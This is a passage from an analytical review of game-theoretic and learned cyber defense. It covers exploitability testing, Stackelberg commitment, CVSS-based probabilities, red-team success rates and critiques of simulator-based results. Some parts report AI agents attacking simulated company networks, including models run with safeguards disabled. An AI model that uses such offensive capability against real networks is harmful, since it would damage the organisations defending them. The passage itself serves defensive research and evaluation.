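Many learned defenders face a less demanding test. CAGE-2, the most popular benchmark for them, simulates a company network with a fixed set of attackers. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) outperforms CARDIFF, an earlier method, by representing its belief as a sample of possible network states. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the attacker new actions, trains attackers against the existing defenders, and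 then retrains the defenders against those attackers, which resembles one round of double oracle. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender on a live testbed against two scripted attackers, a cautious one that withdraws when it detects deception and an opportunistic one. Scripted attackers may react to the defender's actions, but they do not search for weaknesses in that particular defender.

### How good was the attacker?

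Measuring exploitability requires the opponent's best response, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Researchers usually fix the defender's strategy and train an attacker against it instead. The trained attacker can do at most as well as the best one, so the result is a lower bound on the defender's exploitability. A low value may mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker was poorly trained.

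Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used games with known answers to measure how far an attacker's result can fall below the true exploitability. In Leduc poker, a small test game, a trained neural network found 86% of the true exploitability of a player that moves at random. In a large version of poker, it found 99% for a random player but only 69% for one that always calls. A method with built-in poker knowledge found 99% for the player that always calls but only 65% for the random one. Since each attacker gives a lower limit on exploitability, a tester can run several and keep the highest figure.

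If a trained opponent finds no weakness in a program, that is only weak evidence that none exists. In chess, the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues learned to beat an early version of a program, but not later versions. They think it never won against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it learned to beat a program that had won every game against two other programs. It steered the game towards final positions that the program scored wrongly. Tests against standard opponents had missed this weakness, just as scripted attackers could miss one in a network defender.

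The risk is greater when the test attacker overlooks the same things as the defender. MetaDOAR's attacker considers only three devices at a time in a network of 1,000. If the test attacker was trained with the same meta-controller design, the test could miss a weakness involving other devices.

Low exploitability is also a weaker guarantee for the defender in a general-sum game. In a zero-sum game, if the attacker gains little by deviating, the defender loses little. But in a general-sum game, an intruder who gains as much from deleting files as from copying them can switch to deleting without gaining anything, while the defender loses far more.

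### From an equilibrium to a commitment

Double oracle and self-play train each player against an opponent whose strategy is meanwhile held fixed. They stop when neither player can improve against the other, so they are designed to find a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is enough for a defender in a zero-sum game such as Hammar and Stadler's, but not in a general-sum game such as CyGym.

In the earlier example of forensic logging, the defender earns more without logging whatever the intruder does, so training against a fixed intruder always teaches it not to log. If double oracle starts with "don't log" and "attack", it stops at once with a payoff of 1 for the defender, although committing to log half the time would earn the defender 2.5. Other starting points lead to the same result.

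Learning a commitment requires judging each candidate defender policy by how the attacker would respond to it. An outer loop proposes a policy, an inner loop trains an attacker against it, starting from scratch or from a similar attacker, and the outer loop records the defender's payoff against that attacker. Each candidate takes one training run, so testing 200 policies takes 200 runs, while twelve rounds of double oracle take 24.

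Improving the policy in small steps is also unreliable. In the example, the defender gets 2.49 if it logs 51% of the time but 0.51 if it logs 49% of the time, because the intruder switches from staying away to attacking. On either side of one half, logging a little less raises the defender's payoff slightly. A learner that starts above one half and follows this trend will cross the threshold and end up never logging, with a payoff of 1. It has to compare policies on both sides of the threshold, and its attacker must be accurate enough to show where the threshold is.

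Double oracle can still succeed in some of these runs if it solves the small table for the best commitment instead of a Nash equilibrium. For each attacker strategy, a linear program finds the defender's best mix among those that make that strategy the best reply, and the method keeps the best of these mixes. A new attacker is then trained against that mix, and if it finds a better reply, that reply becomes a new column in the table. New defender strategies are harder to find, because "log" is never a best response to anything the intruder does. The modeller has to add such deterrent strategies by hand or search for strategies that change the attacker's reply.

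In general-sum games, limited lookahead has the same weakness as the feedback Stackelberg solution, because a defender who replans in every period cannot credibly threaten an action that would lower its own payoff.

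## How well do these models describe real intrusions?

A trained attacker can expose a bad defense strategy only inside its simulator. In a real network, the probabilities may differ from the simulator's, intruders carry over things that the game's state leaves out, and they may not choose their moves as the game assumes.

### Probabilities from scores and guesses

The usual source of transition probabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates published software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the rating is an exploitability score. In version 3.1 it is

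$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

where the four factors stand for how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without special conditions gets 3.9, the maximum. If the attack also needs conditions outside the attacker's control, it gets 2.2. A modeller who divides by the maximum obtains "probabilities" of 1 and 0.57.

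This formula uses no data on how often attacks succeed. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) acknowledges that CVSS does not estimate the probability of success, but uses the exploitability score for lack of a better indicator. The score is also the same for every organization that runs the software, whether or not anyone monitors the server.

*A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) calculates each exploit's probability by dividing its score by the total for all exploits available in the same state. Two exploits that score 3.9 and 1.3 get probabilities of 75% and 25%, but if only the weaker one is available, it gets 100%. This is the probability that the attacker uses the exploit next, not the probability that it works. In a game, the attacker's strategy should determine that choice.

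Building an attack graph also requires knowing which flaws an intruder can use one after another. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023) points out that existing databases do not record this directly. Practice has only partly changed since then. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) gives each attack step the score of a similar published flaw. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) adds the login requirements and the attacker's observed abilities, but assumes that directly linked programs can always reach each other.

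Other modellers simply choose their parameter values. Lye and Wing relied on intuition, and Kouam and Rass assume the same intruder speed in all their experiments. Bai and Bai, in *Equilibrium Strategy of Attack and Defense in Computer Networks*, call the transition probabilities of stochastic games "somewhat subjective".

A modeller can also start from the time an attack takes. *Cyber Threat Propagation Modeling in Cyber Physical Systems* (Chen, 2022) treats the time an attacker needs to obtain something like a password as exponentially distributed. With a mean of 30 days, the chance of success is about 3.3% each day, however long the attacker has already tried. Suppose the defender resets the password every 90 days and the attacker starts again at once. The attacker then holds a valid password 68% of the time. If the mean is really 90 days, the figure falls to 37%. Chen's means are assumptions,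 so the modeller still has to guess, but a duration is easier to check against experience than a probability.

### Measured success rates

Red-team exercises provide real data, but the data are easy to misread. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) lists a "success rate" for each technique over 145 assessments. These rates add up to 100% within each phase, so each one is the technique's share of the successes in that phase. For initial access, valid accounts (logging in with genuine credentials) have 41% and planting hardware has 0.31%. Even a technique that always works gets a tiny share if testers rarely try it.

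CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) also contains a rate of the right kind. Cracking password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords, gave access to domain administrator accounts in 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments. That chance over a whole assessment corresponds to 20% per period if the team could try in ten periods, or 7% if it could try in thirty.

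The Record reports figures from the previous year's assessments that come closer to a probability for each layer of defense. Defenses at the network border blocked 13% of spearphishing attempts, and defenses on the devices blocked 78% of links or attachments. Multiplying the pass rates (0.87 × 0.22) gives a 19% chance of getting past both layers. But the same assessments put the success rate of spearphishing links at 33%, so the figures cannot all count the same attempts.

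The newest measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which lets AI agents attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. If every step had the same chance of success $p$, then $p^{32} = 0.3$ and $p$ is about 0.96, with a wide margin of 0.92 to 0.99 because there were only ten runs. Equal chances would also give an average of only 18 steps, so the hard steps may come late, although the difference could be luck. A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs, which raises the estimate of $p$ to 0.98.

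These rates depend on the attacker and its budget as much as on the network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents' progress rose with the logarithm of the computing power they used, with no plateau. The rates also go out of date quickly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models, with their safeguards disabled, solved a harder range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. A modeller using GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have entered a rate of 0, when the newer models' rate was 1.

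AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. They therefore measure transition probabilities only for a defender who does nothing, but the game also needs those probabilities for every defender response. Multiplying success rates measured separately for each step may also overstate the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. In work on its *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular observed that AI models often complete individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence.

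### What the intruder remembers

A modeller can use records of past attacks to test the Markov property, which holds when the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and the players' actions. Suppose intruders tried 200 times to get from a workstation to a file server and succeeded 60 times. In 50 of the 200 attempts, the intruder had already read an administrator's email, and 30 of those succeeded. Of the other 150, 30 succeeded. The success rate is 60% with the email and 20% without it, so a state that records only "controls the workstation" fails the test. The overall rate of 30% is too low for intruders who have read the email and too high for those who haven't.

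Stolen credentials make such failures common. CISA reports that its teams used valid accounts in 42% of the cases in which they kept their access. In the three-layer example, an evicted intruder that uses stolen passwords to return straight to its old position has a 0.157 chance of success over four periods, instead of 0.113. One intruder's progress may also help another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress an earlier, different model had left on a system.

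Adding "has read the administrator's email" to the state restores the Markov property but doubles the number of states. *CyGATE* (2025) links the phases through a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few others. This leaves the modeller fewer probabilities to specify, but a solver must still track every fact that matters later.

The Markov property can also fail when an intruder's chance of success depends on how long they have been trying. An intruder who works through a list of possible passwords in ten days has a 10% chance of finding the right one on the first day and, if still searching, is certain to find it on the tenth. A Markov model with a constant 10% daily chance gives only a 65% chance of finding it within the ten days. Chen found that the Markov chain's assumption of equally long actions works well for the quick final phase of an attack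 on a power grid, but not for the long preparation.

Memoryless models also ignore what failed attempts reveal about an intruder's skill. Suppose half of all intruders get through a layer with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half never do. The average success rate on a first attempt is 0.25. A memoryless model with that rate predicts that 94% get through within ten attempts, but the true figure is 50%. AISI saw an AI model, GLM-5.2, keep pace with a stronger one up to step 11 and then stall. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for one step or the ability to plan over a long attack. The remedy is to include the intruder's skill in the state. The defender cannot see that skill, so the model becomes a game with hidden types.

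### How well intruders choose

In a zero-sum game, assuming an optimal attacker is cautious, because an attacker who errs can only do worse against the defender's equilibrium strategy. In a general-sum game, an attacker's mistake may hurt both sides, so the assumption can make a defense worse.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) argues that stress, habit and limited attention distort the choices of professional attackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) presents data for testing this from three experiments. In each, 19 or 20 skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network of about 40 machines. Only the first and third experiments contained triggers for particular biases. One trigger was a notes file pointing to credentials that gave faster access than another available route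 but carried a higher risk of detection. Others were accounts with misleading administrative names, and false leads that rewarded persistence on a dead end.

The design lets researchers compare behavior with and without triggers. However, the experiments ran one after another, and the second added survey questions about reasoning and mood, so differences between them may not come from the triggers alone. The participants also had a fixed amount of time and did not risk their careers or prison.

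*Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) describes satisficing, a simple alternative to optimal choice, as stopping the search at the first strategy that is good enough. CISA's teams work somewhat like this, because they look for the easiest and most opportunistic way in.

Another alternative is to assume that the attacker chooses better actions more often, but not always. In the forensic logging example, suppose the intruder picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{5u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff. The 5 is invented, and a lower number would mean more mistakes.

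| Defender logs | Payoff against an optimal intruder | Intruder who errs attacks | Payoff against that intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 2.49 | 48% of the time | 1.54 |
| 80% of the time | 2.20 | 5% of the time | 2.10 |

When the defender logs 51% of the time, the two actions are worth almost the same to the intruder, so small errors lead to many attacks. Logging 80% of the time instead lowers the defender's payoff by 0.29 if the intruder is perfect and raises it by 0.56 if the intruder errs. A defender unsure whether the intruder will err should therefore log at a rate some distance from the Stackelberg solution, which lies at the intruder's point of indifference.

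AI agents could bring attackers closer to optimal play, since those that solved Zero Energy found routes its designers had not planned. But such tests have no defender, so they don't show whether agents can work out a defender's policy and exploit it.

### Results from the modeller's own simulator

Many papers test a strategy in a simulator built from the same assumptions as the game. *Stackelberg Game Optimization for Proactive Cyber Defense Based on Attack Behavior Simulation*, a July 2026 preprint, shows how much can depend on those assumptions. Its defender simulates the attack 1,000 times in each of five phases and scores how well the simulations match the real moves, from 0 to 1. The defender's payoff includes a bonus proportional to this score. All the methods used for comparison are given a score of 0, so only the proposed method can earn the bonus.

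The proposed method earned a payoff of 2.90, against 2.67 for a Nash equilibrium without commitment. The payoff includes a bonus for good prediction, whether or not the prediction prevents any damage. Without this bonus the method would have earned 2.42, so its whole advantage comes from how the payoff is defined. The abstract gives the gain as 4.9% and the body as 8.6%. The sensitivity test varies the size of the bonus and the discount factor, but not the chance that an attack succeeds.

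What appears to be the published version is much more careful. Shen, He and Zhang, in *Simulation-Informed Bayesian Stackelberg Defense for Multi-Stage Cyber Attacks*, use the simulations to update the defender's belief about the type of attacker. In 30 paired trials on a simulated network of ten nodes, they compared this with a defender who never updates its belief:

| | Fixed belief | Belief updated by simulation |
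|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff before simulation costs | 2.141 | 2.197 |
| Attacks that succeed | 69.1% | 68.6% |

Both differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be luck within this simulator, but they amount to only one fewer successful attack in 200. The method did not differ significantly from one that updated its belief with a rough table of likelihoods instead, and the penalty for running the simulations (0.08) exceeded the gain (0.056). Shen and colleagues conclude that simulation is not automatically worthwhile when a usable reference model exists.

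The solver's running time stayed near 0.39 seconds as the network grew from 10 to 100 nodes. Each player has five actions per phase, so adding nodes apparently does not enlarge the game. Running time grew quickly with the number of actions and attacker types, because the solver checks every combination of the attacker types' replies. With five actions, there are 125 combinations for three types and almost ten million for ten.

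Bai and Bai report a far larger effect. In their game, the defender sends true or false signals about its system over seven stages. With eight security resources, their strategy had a success rate of 96.68%, against 39.14% for spreading the resources evenly and 30.45% for a single-stage Stackelberg strategy. They count every experiment in which the attacker did not attack as a success.

With eight resources, the attacker launched about 30 attacks against the proposed strategy and 1,000 against each of the others. If each strategy faced 1,000 experiments, attacks that never happened account for nearly all of the 96.68%, and few of the launched attacks can have been detected. Deterrence is a real benefit, but here it depends on a simulated attacker that considers the signals and gives up when the expected profit is too low. In a test on a larger network, the proposed strategy's average defense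 benefit was 273, about 5% higher than the next best method's 261.

Hammar and Stadler provide stronger evidence by testing with real services and exploits on an emulated network, but their attackers still follow the game's list of actions.

### Ranking defenses with uncertain numbers

A modeller may reply that the numbers need not be exact as long as they rank the defenses correctly. Chen argues similarly that a single risk value means little, but the differences between values show which part of a system is most at risk.

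Chen's results also show how easily a ranking of attacks by risk can change. In a model of a power grid, risk is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the power lost. Attacking two substations at once has a success probability of 0.210 and an average loss of 1,306 megawatts, for a risk of 274. Attacking three has a probability of 0.147 and an average loss of 2,000 megawatts, for a risk of 294. (Chen calls the attack on two riskier, which is true only of the worst case.) The ranking would reverse if the probability for three were 0.136 instead of 0.147, and the assumed times used to calculate these probabilities are far less precise than that difference.

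The way to test a ranking is to change a number, solve the game again and see whether the order survives. In the three-layer network with four periods, the defender could buy one of two upgrades. A patch lowers the success of an unwatched route 2 from 0.5 to 0.3. Better monitoring stops and evicts every intruder on the watched route. The least certain number is the success of an unwatched route 1, which has been 0.8 so far. Backward induction gives the attacker's chance of success from the start:

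| Success of unwatched route 1 | No upgrade | Patch | Better monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| 0.8 | 0.113 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| 1.0 | 0.130 | 0.057 | 0.077 |

Either upgrade is better than none in every row, but which upgrade is better depends on the uncertain number. Monitoring is better below about 0.64, and the patch is better above it. A defender who is sure that the true value is at least 0.7 can buy the patch without measuring further. One who thinks it is between 0.6 and 0.7 can buy either, because the difference is small in that range.

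The same test works for doubtful assumptions. For example, monitoring is less useful if evicted intruders return at once with stolen passwords. At 0.8, the attacker's chance is then 0.066 with the patch and 0.090 with monitoring, and the point where the two defenses change order falls from 0.64 to 0.56. The patch is therefore better at 0.8 under either assumption.

Changing one number at a time can miss cases where the ranking of defenses reverses only if two numbers change together. A modeller can instead draw all the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges, solve the game for each draw and count how often each defense ranks first. This requires solving the game hundreds of times, so it is practical only for games that solve quickly. It also cannot reveal attack routes that are missing from the attack graph.
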